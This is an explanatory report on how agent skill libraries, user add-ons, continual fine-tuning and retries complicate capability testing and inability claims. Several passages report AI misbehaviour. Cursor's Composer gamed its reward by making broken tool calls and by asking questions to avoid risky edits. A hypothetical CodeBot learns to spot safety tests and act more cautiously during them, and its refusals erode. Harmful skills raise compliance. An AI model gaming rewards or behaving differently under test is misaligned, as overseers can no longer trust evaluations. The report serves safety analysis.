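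SkillEvolBench has so far found little sign that self-made skills help agents with tasks that combine skills. They changed the success rate on these tasks by less than two percentage points in either direction, and the agents solved none of the combined tasks in the communication and scheduling group under any condition. But with only 30 combined tasks per model, the results can't rule out a modest effect, and the models tested are older than the current ones.

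Some newer models did better in the robot experiments when they could choose skills from several tasks. Choosing up to three skills, rather than having only the skill for the task at hand, raised first-try success from 67.5 to 80 per cent for Opus 5 and from 90 to 97.5 per cent for Fable 5.1, but lowered it from 67.5 to 52.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks shared steps such as grasping an object and placing it somewhere, so they were an easier test than tasks that require combining unrelated skills.

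### When a library gets in its own way

Choosing the right skill gets harder as an agent's library grows. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), the GPT models tested became much worse at this once a library passed roughly 50 to 100 skills. The libraries were artificial, and the experiments measured only whether the agent chose the right skill, not whether it finished the task.

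Problems can begin much earlier when an agent has to choose a skill while working. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave agents one relevant skill and added unrelated ones. Agents usually used the relevant skill when it was the only one, but did so less often when there were ten. Increasing the number to 30 made little further difference. In most failures, the agent opened no skill rather than the wrong one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports the same behaviour in growing libraries. Hiding the descriptions of irrelevant skills largely solved the problem, so the agents could use the right skill but were distracted by those descriptions.

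Skills on similar subjects can also displace each other. In the *Skill++* (2026) tests, most selection errors occurred because a new skill resembled the one the agent needed, or because general and duplicate skills took up the available places. Rewriting each new skill's description to distinguish it from older skills prevented most of the loss.

A skill's contents can also deteriorate. An agent may keep editing a general rule to fit its latest case, add so many details that the skill becomes hard to use, or overwrite something that worked. *SKILL-KD* (2026) documents all three problems in the edit histories of skill libraries. A skill can also become too specialised. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a skill for reading PDF files improved scores by 6 to 12 points in the job for which the agent had refined it, but such a skill lowered scores by 5 to 7.5 points in a different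 job.

An agent that saves a faulty skill can repeat the fault in later tasks, as Zhao and colleagues observed. GPT-5.3-Codex used its stored skills in 85 per cent of tasks, yet scored six points lower than it did without them. Almost every model could write a skill, but the models that gained most were better at recognising and repairing bad ones. They also tended to keep small libraries. Opus 4.6 ended with about one skill per group of eight or nine related tasks, while Qwen-Coder-Next accumulated more than five per group, used them in only 12 per cent of tasks and gained nothing.

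These failures limit what agents currently gain from their own libraries and make a poor test result harder to interpret. An agent that fails a task with 200 skills installed may succeed if a user removes all but the relevant one. To find out what a library makes possible, testers therefore need to try the agent with only the most relevant skills installed, as well as with the whole library.

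## What can skill files, plug-ins and knowledge bases from users add?

An agent can also gain abilities from the people who use it. Suppose the company in the invoice example wants its agent to do more of the bookkeeping. An accountant writes out the month-end procedure, a technician connects the agent to the bank's payment system, and a colleague loads ten years of contracts into a searchable store. These additions give the agent a new procedure, a new action and new information, and the agent's developer did not write or test any of them. In the notation of the first section, the procedure and the contracts change the stored state M(t), the bank connection changes the harness H(t), and the weights stay the same.

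### Procedures, actions and information

Users usually supply a procedure as a skill file, which is the same kind of folder that agents write for themselves. A text file called SKILL.md contains the name, description and instructions, and the folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads such a folder in stages. At startup the agent reads only the name and description, which take 30 to 100 tokens. If the skill seems to fit the task, it reads the instructions, typically 200 to 5,000 tokens, and it opens the scripts and other files only when it needs them. A user can therefore install many skills without filling the context window. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), the scripts run with the agent's privileges, so a skill can do anything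 the agent has permission to do.

A plug-in, or tool connection, gives the agent a function to call, such as "send this payment", which software outside the model carries out. Many connections use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that fixes what inputs each function accepts and what form its results take.

A knowledge base gives an agent information from a collection of documents. Software splits the documents into short passages, finds the ones closest in meaning to the agent's question and adds them to the context. This helps most with facts the model never saw in training, such as a company's contracts or last week's prices.

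In practice the categories overlap, because a skill file can include both the web address of a data source and a script that downloads the data.

### What human-written skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of skill files. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and cybersecurity, most of which would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times without skills and three times with human-written ones. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

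The largest gains came on tasks where the agents lacked a specialised procedure. One task asked which river stations were at risk of flooding, given records of water flow. Without skills, the agents improvised their own statistics and succeeded once in 54 attempts. With a skill that set out the US Geological Survey's standard method, they succeeded 37 times. On a task about detecting network intrusions, 18 different systems failed all 54 attempts without skills. Given a folder of instructions, they succeeded 44 times. A tester who had seen only the failures would have had what looked like strong evidence that the systems couldn't do the task.

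Skills can also make up for a weaker model. The small model MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9 per cent of tasks with skills, while the stronger GLM 5.1 solved 32.7 per cent without them.

The average gain probably overstates what a skill does for a typical task, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and picked skills from the top quarter by quality. Even with this selection, skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the agent followed a heavy procedure when a simple approach would have worked. The gain was only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest skill files, compared with about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length files.

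### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write the skills instead of humans. In one session, an agent wrote skills for a task without solving it. In a fresh session, an agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
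| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did worse with self-written skills than with no skills in all three cases, partly because of how the test was designed. When Li and colleagues read a small set of records, they found that most of the agents on Codex and Gemini CLI had never opened the skills. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up effort on writing the skill instead of doing the task. Errors in the skills also hurt results. In a task about a scanned 3D object, the agent wrote in the first session that the measurements were in millimetres. In the second session, it relied on this and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill warned against this assumption.

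Self-written skills did better in other experiments on versions of the same benchmark. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), Codex scored 44.8 per cent without skills, 47.5 with skills it had created and 57.6 with human-written ones. In *SkillEvolver* (2026), the agent works on training tasks and then refines its skill. A skill written in one pass scored 32.0 per cent, against 43.6 per cent for human-written skills, but after one round of refinement the system's skills beat the human-written ones by more than ten points. Human-written skills still did better on about a quarter of the tasks, mostly those with unusual conventions. Percentages from different papers are not directly comparable because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out.

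These results fit SkillLearnBench's finding that instructions written by models help but leave out much of what people include. They also fit the conclusion of a second survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), that libraries which check a skill before storing it usually perform better than libraries that accept whatever the agent proposes.

An agent can also gain more from combining a user's skills with its own experience than from either alone. *VeriHarness* (2026) tested this with skills for checking an agent's work on spreadsheets and professional tasks. A library that the model built from scratch, using its failures, beat a human-written library on new tasks. The best results came when the model started with the human-written library and improved it, which added 6.8 points on one benchmark and 3.7 on the other. Testers who measure human-written skills and self-improvement separately could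 therefore miss part of the gain from using both.

### Skills for hacking and other harmful tasks

Few studies measure how much skills add to a dangerous ability. The closest is *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed 180 runs of a hacking agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent attempted 15 capture-the-flag challenges three times at each of four levels of written guidance. It succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts with only descriptions of its tools, 37 with lessons from earlier sessions, 38 with human-written guides and 39 with everything. The four extra successes between the first and last levels could easily be chance, and the data fit anything from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 25.

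Chacko and colleagues suggest that skills matter less when the environment quickly shows the agent its mistakes. A hacking tool returns an error within seconds, so the agent can correct itself without written advice. Badhe and colleagues present this as proven in their survey, but Chacko and colleagues call it a hypothesis and offer another explanation, that the agent already succeeded in 78 per cent of its attempts without guidance, which left little room for improvement. Agents in the SkillsBench tests started much lower, and skills raised their success on seven cybersecurity tasks from 29.5 to 48.4 per cent.

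If the hypothesis is right, the quick feedback that helps an agent write good notes about hacking also reduces its need for them. An expert's written procedure could add more in laboratory biology, where feedback is slow. None of these experiments tests this directly.

Public collections also contain skills that people could use to do harm. *HarmfulSkillBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, looked for skills that support harms such as cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations. According to Badhe and colleagues, the audit covered 98,440 skills and found that agents complied with harmful requests substantially more often when such a skill was already installed, particularly when the request did not openly state its harmful purpose. This is mainly evidence about whether agents are willing to help with harmful tasks. Testers checking a claim that a model is unable to do such tasks remove its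 refusals anyway, so they would still need to know whether the skill lets an agent finish a harmful task that it would otherwise fail.

### Measuring an add-on in training compute

Before skill files existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put a size on everything that people add to a model after its main training. They sorted these enhancements into five kinds:

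- tools, such as a web browser or calculator
- prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step
- scaffolding, the programs that turn a model into an agent
- solution choice, in which the system generates many answers and picks one
- data, meaning better examples for fine-tuning

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a reading test, so Davidson and colleagues converted both into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and the same model with an enhancement scores p*. They estimate the compute C′ that would have raised an unenhanced model to p*. The compute-equivalent gain is then

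CEG = C′ / C

Their first example is Toolformer, a fairly small model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. With its tools it beat the much larger GPT-3, which had no tools and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. An unenhanced model would therefore have needed more than GPT-3's compute to match it, and

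CEG > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21

The fine-tuning used about a thousandth as much compute as the original training. But the gain depended on the task. Toolformer did not improve much at translation, even though it had a translation tool. The estimate is rough because the two models came from different families.

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues examined improved a model's abilities more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The researchers concluded that many more people could improve a model this way than could afford to train one. They advised testers to use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

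The measure fails when an enhancement adds an ability that no amount of training could, which is the case that matters most for inability claims. One example from Davidson and colleagues is an agent built from GPT-4 that controlled a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several chemicals. A model that only produces text cannot operate a robot however long it is trained, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for such cases.

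Li and colleagues' approach avoids this problem by running the same system on the same task with and without the add-on, which works even when the first score is zero. They report the difference in points and also the normalised gain, a measure from physics teaching that gives the share of remaining failures the add-on removes:

g = (score with skills − score without) / (100 − score without)

On the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.5's score rose from 51.5 to 67.3 per cent and MiniMax M2.7's from 18.1 to 34.9. These gains are similar, at about 16 and 17 points, but GPT-5.5 removed 32.6 per cent of its failures and MiniMax only 20.5 per cent. Neither the point gain nor the share of failures removed converts into compute, so this method updates Davidson and colleagues' work without replacing compute as their common unit. Someone testing a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability mostly needs the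 model's raw score with the best add-on, to compare with the danger threshold.

### Testing what users might install

A developer can test an agent with all the tools it ships, but it cannot list all the tools that users will add. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and about two million a few months later, though they could download only 767,430 of them. Companies also write private skills and connect private databases. The user's choice of harness also affects performance. With the same human-written skills, Opus 4.7 solved 61.2 per cent of tasks in Claude Code and 53.1 per cent in OpenHands.

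One reply is that developers can sample public add-ons and test them. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, with 34,198 public skills and 84 SkillsBench tasks. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on who chose the skill.

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Human-written skills for the task, with orders to read them all | 55.4% |
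| The same skills, with the agent free to ignore them | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with unrelated ones | 43.5% |
| Search of the public collection with the human-written skills added | 40.1% |
| Search of the public collection alone | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Public skills added only three points, and two weaker models did slightly worse with them than with none. This is reassuring about ordinary users who install whatever a search turns up, but a determined user who finds or writes the right skill and tells the agent to read it could gain 20 points. Liu and colleagues also had agents adapt the skills they found to each task. Searching for skills and adapting them raised Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of computer work, from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent, even though nobody had written skills for those tasks.

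A sample can also miss the one skill that matters. A random sample of 34,198 from two million has less than a 2 per cent chance of including any particular skill. Testers can do better by searching for skills relevant to their proxy tasks, but in Liu and colleagues' test the best search method returned only about two-thirds of the right skills in its top five results. A search also cannot find private skills or ones published later.

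The registries' own checks do not fill the gap. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, studied 26,502 skills on the registry ClawHub. The platform's signals marked more than 30 per cent as suspicious or malicious, and many others lacked complete safety information. Such scans mostly look for skills that would harm the person who installs them, for example by stealing passwords, so a clear, honest guide to a dangerous procedure could pass. Badhe and colleagues also cite work in which skills that were harmless separately became risky when an agent used them together, so even a complete check of individual skills would not test the combinations.

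Testers can get a better estimate by making the add-ons themselves. They could ask specialists to write the best skills they can for each proxy task, connect the relevant tools, load a good reference library and instruct the agent to use all of it. If the system still fails by a wide margin, a user's improvised add-on is unlikely to change the result. An attacker with secret knowledge might do better than the testers' specialists.

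Whether a developer can monitor add-ons after release depends on where the model runs. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the inputs and outputs of their hosted models and cut off risky enhancements. This could work for skill files, because the agent must read a skill's instructions to follow them, and that text passes through the developer's servers. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor add-ons this way, because users can run the model on their own computers.

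## What happens when the model's weights change during deployment?

Notes, skills and plug-ins give a model new things to read or new actions to take without changing its weights. Some developers also repeatedly update the model's weights with data from its own deployment. This is called continual fine-tuning, and it changes W(t) in the notation of the first section.

Each update is a short round of ordinary training. A program measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the developer wants and expresses the gap as a number, the loss L. It then calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

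W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L

Here ∇L is the list of those responses, one for each weight, and η sets the size of the step.

The invoice agent's note about 5,000-row exports was a sentence in a file that anyone could read, correct or delete. If the agent had learned the same fact through weight updates, the fact would exist as tiny changes to billions of numbers, mixed with everything else the model learned in those updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) likens deleting a document to fixing a reference, and removing a lesson from the weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but this also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

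Storing a lesson in the weights also has advantages. The model doesn't have to retrieve the lesson from a memory store or use context window space for it, and one update reaches every user at once.

### A coding assistant that learns from its users

The best-documented example comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab feature guesses what a programmer will do next and shows the guess as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains the model on those choices. In a simplified version of their scheme, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

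0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so training teaches the model to make a suggestion only when it has at least that chance. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor releases the new version and collects users' reactions to it, which takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. It made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) if they gave the model the same number of opportunities.

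Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the loop in March 2026:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version.
2. It turns their reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept an edit or sent an annoyed reply.
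3. It adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to make sure that performance has not dropped.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains in usefulness are modest, and they don't show whether Composer gained any new abilities.

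The tests in step 4 check whether the new version does anything worse. A developer who relies on an inability claim would also have to check whether it does any dangerous tasks better, possibly several times a day. Participants in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise had 16 hours to write their plans, and Cursor could release three new versions in that time.

Composer also picked up habits that Cursor did not want. At first, Cursor threw away examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer got no penalty for them and began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward.

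Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than in simulated training, because real people complain when their work doesn't get done. This is persuasive for faults that annoy users, but a user who wants help with something harmful won't complain when the model provides it.

Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would give testers several sets of weights to examine, each changing separately. Other developers can build similar systems. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software that receives user feedback, computes rewards, updates the model and returns the new weights to the live service. The software's designers suggest trying this first on users who opt in.

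### Do frontier laboratories do this?

Composer is a specialised coding product, and Cursor built version 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Developers of the leading general-purpose models have usually collected feedback, trained a new version and tested it in separate stages, then released it with its weights frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why this is prudent. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users might eventually make it forget its original training.

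In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, and judged it still fairly distant. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also reports that no frontier model could learn by updating its weights in deployment. Grok 4.20, which xAI launched in February, is a possible exception. According to *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on the blog of the retailer Basenor, xAI updates the model every week based on real-world use. This is weak evidence, and the description would also fit ordinary weekly releases of newly trained versions. As of December 2026, no frontier laboratory is publicly known to update a general-purpose model continuously from live use.

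*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies will avoid releasing agents whose updates are both opaque (people can't read what the agent has learned) and unbounded (nothing limits how far it moves from the tested version). Companies might instead use these agents internally, share them with trusted partners and release tested snapshots. A claim that a snapshot lacks some ability would then not cover the more experienced version inside the company. The post also predicts that open-source developers will release unbounded agents once the technique is widespread, which could push companies to do the same.

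### Models that write their own training data

Cursor's loop depends on a large number of users, but a model can also learn from a single document. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data. The model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. The researchers fine-tune the model on that list, then ask it questions about the passage without showing it the text. When the list improves the answers, they train the model to write more lists like it.

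The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and passages from a standard reading test. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own lists, before practice at writing them | 39.7% | 41.0% |
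| The passage and lists written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own lists, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on the bare text of passages, it learned almost nothing, so a model doesn't necessarily absorb everything in its training data. It improved when the material was restated in a form that was easier to learn. Even then, it missed more than half the questions, although the researchers had chosen passages it could understand when they were in its context. For a few known facts, a saved note would work better.

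SEAL also builds on test-time training, which temporarily adapts the weights to the input at hand. Zweiger and colleagues tested this with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on visual puzzles that give a few worked examples and ask for the next answer. The model solved none when it only read the examples. When it first trained on altered copies of them, using settings it had learned to choose, 72.5 per cent of attempts succeeded. The researchers had picked puzzles that test-time training could solve and used only eight in the final test, so the figure is weak evidence about puzzles in general. But a test with frozen weights would have given a score of zero on tasks that the model could do after a little training.

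### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Training a model on something new can make it worse at what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In SEAL, scores on earlier passages gradually declined as the model learned new ones. New training can also weaken a model's safety training, because its refusals depend on the same weights as its skills.

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can weaken its safety training. In the experiment that made this widely known, described in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from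 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. They suggest that the models may forget some of their safety training, and that training a model to be more helpful may work against its caution.

A deployed model may go through many such updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two small open models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Averaged over all six possible orders, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B complied with rose from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent, and Mistral-7B's rose from 52.1 to 68.7 per cent. The order made a large difference. Llama's rate was only 10.4 per cent after training on science questions first, but averaged 47.7 per cent after sequences that ended with them.

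The models kept their new skills much better than their refusals, losing on average no more than 2.3 points on the tasks they had learned earlier. A developer who checked only task performance would have missed the decline in refusals.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested replay, in which a developer mixes old material into each new round of training. They used 500 safety examples in two ways. The first trained the model to give the right answer to each example, which was sometimes a refusal. The second trained it to keep its outputs on those examples close to the original model's. The table shows averages over three of the six orders. The "harmless" requests were chosen because they sound harmful.

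| Training | Mistral: complied with harmful requests | Mistral: refused harmless requests | Llama: complied with harmful requests | Llama: refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay, practising right answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Replay, staying close to the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
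| Both kinds of replay | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay prevented the loss, but training on refusals made Mistral refuse about two-thirds of the harmless requests. Keeping the updated model close to the original had few side effects, but it also preserved Mistral's original tendency to help with harmful requests.

Another approach is to protect the parts of the model that matter most for safety. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) estimates which combinations of weight changes most affect safe behaviour and largely blocks further training from making them. After medical, legal and coding training, Llama-2-7B-Chat's combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Performance on the three subjects was only 1.3 points lower. Both studies used small models and three rounds of training, far fewer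 than a product updated every few hours would go through.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. One possible check is to track the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado scored its similarity to the original from 0 to 1. In Mistral, the score fell to 0.74 after training without replay and to 0.72 after practice with right answers. The first model complied with most harmful requests and the second with almost none, so a developer could not have identified the safer model from that score alone.

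Weaker refusals do not disprove a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but they matter when a developer relies on safeguards instead, as Anthropic does for known biological weapons.

### Three ways a learning assistant could outgrow its tests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. It gives three scenarios for what could happen, but nobody has observed any of them in a deployed product.

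In the first, capability drift, security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it learns from these conversations to exploit flaws better, although nobody intended this. The likelihood of this drift depends on the training method. Cursor's loop rewards behaviour that users like, so it would improve CodeBot's exploits mainly if users were asking for them and approving the results. A system trained on the content of conversations could absorb the researchers' knowledge more directly, though SEAL's results suggest it would have to rework the material first.

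The second scenario is refusal erosion. Users sometimes object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, because giving way usually pleases people. The experiments on harmless fine-tuning show that refusals can weaken, but the training in those experiments was unrelated to refusals. Composer's broken tool calls are closer to this scenario because they involved a model trained on live feedback that learned to exploit a flaw in its reward.

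In the third, CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of safety tests and becomes more cautious when it sees them. Anthropic has found signs of test recognition even in models with frozen weights, but learning from users could strengthen the tendency. Testing the model more often might not help, because a model that also learns from its tests could learn to pass them without becoming safer. The essay's suggested responses include limits on how far a model may drift and expiry dates for test results.

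### Knowledge that developers filtered out

Some developers remove dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, from the text they first train a model on. A model that never learned the subject can't reveal it when someone removes its refusals, so filtering supports an inability claim more directly than refusal training does. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites 2025 work by O'Brien and colleagues that found filtering to be the strongest current defence against malicious fine-tuning.

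Learning in deployment could undo this protection. An agent can look up missing information with a search tool or in a user's knowledge base, but it can take in and connect only a limited amount at once. Repeated weight updates could let it build up knowledge of the subject over months. A malicious user could also supply the material in small pieces. Companies that let customers fine-tune models can screen a whole dataset before training begins, but a filter that checks one innocuous-looking conversation at a time has much less evidence to work from.

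Notes may be a poor substitute for weight updates here. The same post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that language models struggle with large bodies of interconnected ideas when nothing similar was in their original training. If so, an agent whose training data was filtered to remove a subject could keep extensive notes on it and still use them badly. Byrnes doubts that language models could keep developing new fields on their own even with weight updates, but relearning a field that people have already written down is easier. SEAL shows only that a small model can partly learn short, easy passages through weight updates.

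A developer could choose not to update the model on any exchange that a monitor flags. If the agent stores what it learns in written notes instead, the monitor can also check the notes themselves.

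## Does retrying with a memory of failure differ from starting afresh?

An agent can use its memory of a failed attempt when it retries a task, but an agent with no memory may also succeed on a second try by luck. To find out what the memory adds, researchers have to compare retries that use it with fresh attempts, in which the agent gets the original instructions and a restored workspace but nothing from earlier runs. In the character-drawing experiment, Wu and You let only the agents with notes retry, so some of the 0.9 to 4.9 points that retries added may have been luck.

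### How chances add up

Suppose an agent has a chance p of succeeding on each fresh attempt, and no attempt affects another. It fails once with probability 1 − p and K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that it succeeds at least once in K attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success on each of 10 independent attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if it learns nothing between attempts.

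If the agent remembers its failures and each one raises its next chance of success by 3 percentage points, that chance rises from 5 per cent on the first attempt to 32 per cent on the tenth. The chance of failing all ten times is 0.95 × 0.92 × … × 0.68, or about 12 per cent, so the agent succeeds at least once with probability 88 per cent. Memory can also mislead the agent. If the first failure lowers the chance of success to 2 per cent on every later attempt, the agent fails all ten times with probability 0.95 × 0.98⁹, or about 79 per cent, and succeeds at least once with probability 21 per cent.

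| Chance of success on each attempt | Within 3 attempts | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% (fresh attempts) | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 5%, rising 3 points after each failure | 22% | 44% | 88% |
| 5%, then 2% after the first failure | 9% | 12% | 21% |

With these invented numbers, a test that allows one attempt would give all three agents the same score. A developer who erased the agent's memory after every session would prevent the 88 per cent case but not the 40 per cent one.

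Running more fresh trials gives a better estimate of p, the chance that a single fresh attempt succeeds. But if an agent fails 50 times out of 50, p could still be as high as about 5.8 per cent (the usual 95 per cent confidence limit), because an agent with that p fails 50 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Such an agent would have a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts. To show with the same confidence that ten fresh attempts have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a success, testers would need about 585 failures in a row.

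Even that would not rule out learning. Suppose an agent has no chance of doing the task on its first attempt, but its chance of success rises by 3 percentage points after each failure. It would fail every fresh trial, yet succeed within ten linked attempts 78 per cent of the time.

### When a failed attempt gets in the way

An agent often retries in the same session, so its context still contains the wrong turns of the first attempt. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, calls this context contamination and models it with two chances of success: p0 for the first attempt and a lower p1 for every attempt after a failure. The agent succeeds immediately with probability p0. Otherwise, it has K − 1 attempts left at the lower chance, so its overall chance is

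p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)]

The 21 per cent in the table comes from this formula, with p0 = 0.05 and p1 = 0.02. If p0 and p1 are equal, the formula reduces to the one for fresh attempts.

Yang applied the model to figures from Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent solved 76.1 per cent on the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved 98.6 per cent within three. The contamination formula matches the observed 81.2 per cent if p1, the chance of success on each retry, is 11.3 per cent.

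That match is weak evidence, because Yang chose p1 to produce it. An agent that always solved 73 per cent of the tasks and had an 11.3 per cent chance on each attempt at the rest would also score 76.1 and then 81.2 per cent, without any contamination. Yang also proves that clearing the context before a retry always helps, but the proof relies on the model's assumption that the agent never learns from a failure.

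*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that seeing a failed tool call made small language models more likely to repeat the call. Extra attempts can help such a model only if the harness makes them differ.

### Some tasks are much harder than others

The formula for fresh attempts also gives the wrong result when people apply it to an average success rate over tasks of varying difficulty. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. The first attempt solves half the tasks. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt raises the total only to 59 per cent. The formula predicts 75 per cent because it treats every task as having a 50 per cent chance.

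Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of the coding agent OpenHands with GPT-5, again on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 59.7 per cent of the tasks with one fresh attempt, 66.1 per cent with two, 68.5 per cent with three and 70.0 per cent with four. If all the tasks were equally hard for the agent, four attempts would solve about 97 per cent (1 − 0.403⁴). The average cost of a solved task rose from $0.70 to $1.32, and each extra task solved by a fourth attempt cost about $10.

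Testers may need to continue after a curve flattens like this, because an inability claim concerns particular dangerous tasks, and the average can hide a task that the agent would eventually solve. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the failure rate on any one task falls exponentially as attempts increase. The average failure rate over a benchmark can fall much more slowly if the agent has a tiny chance of success on many of the tasks.

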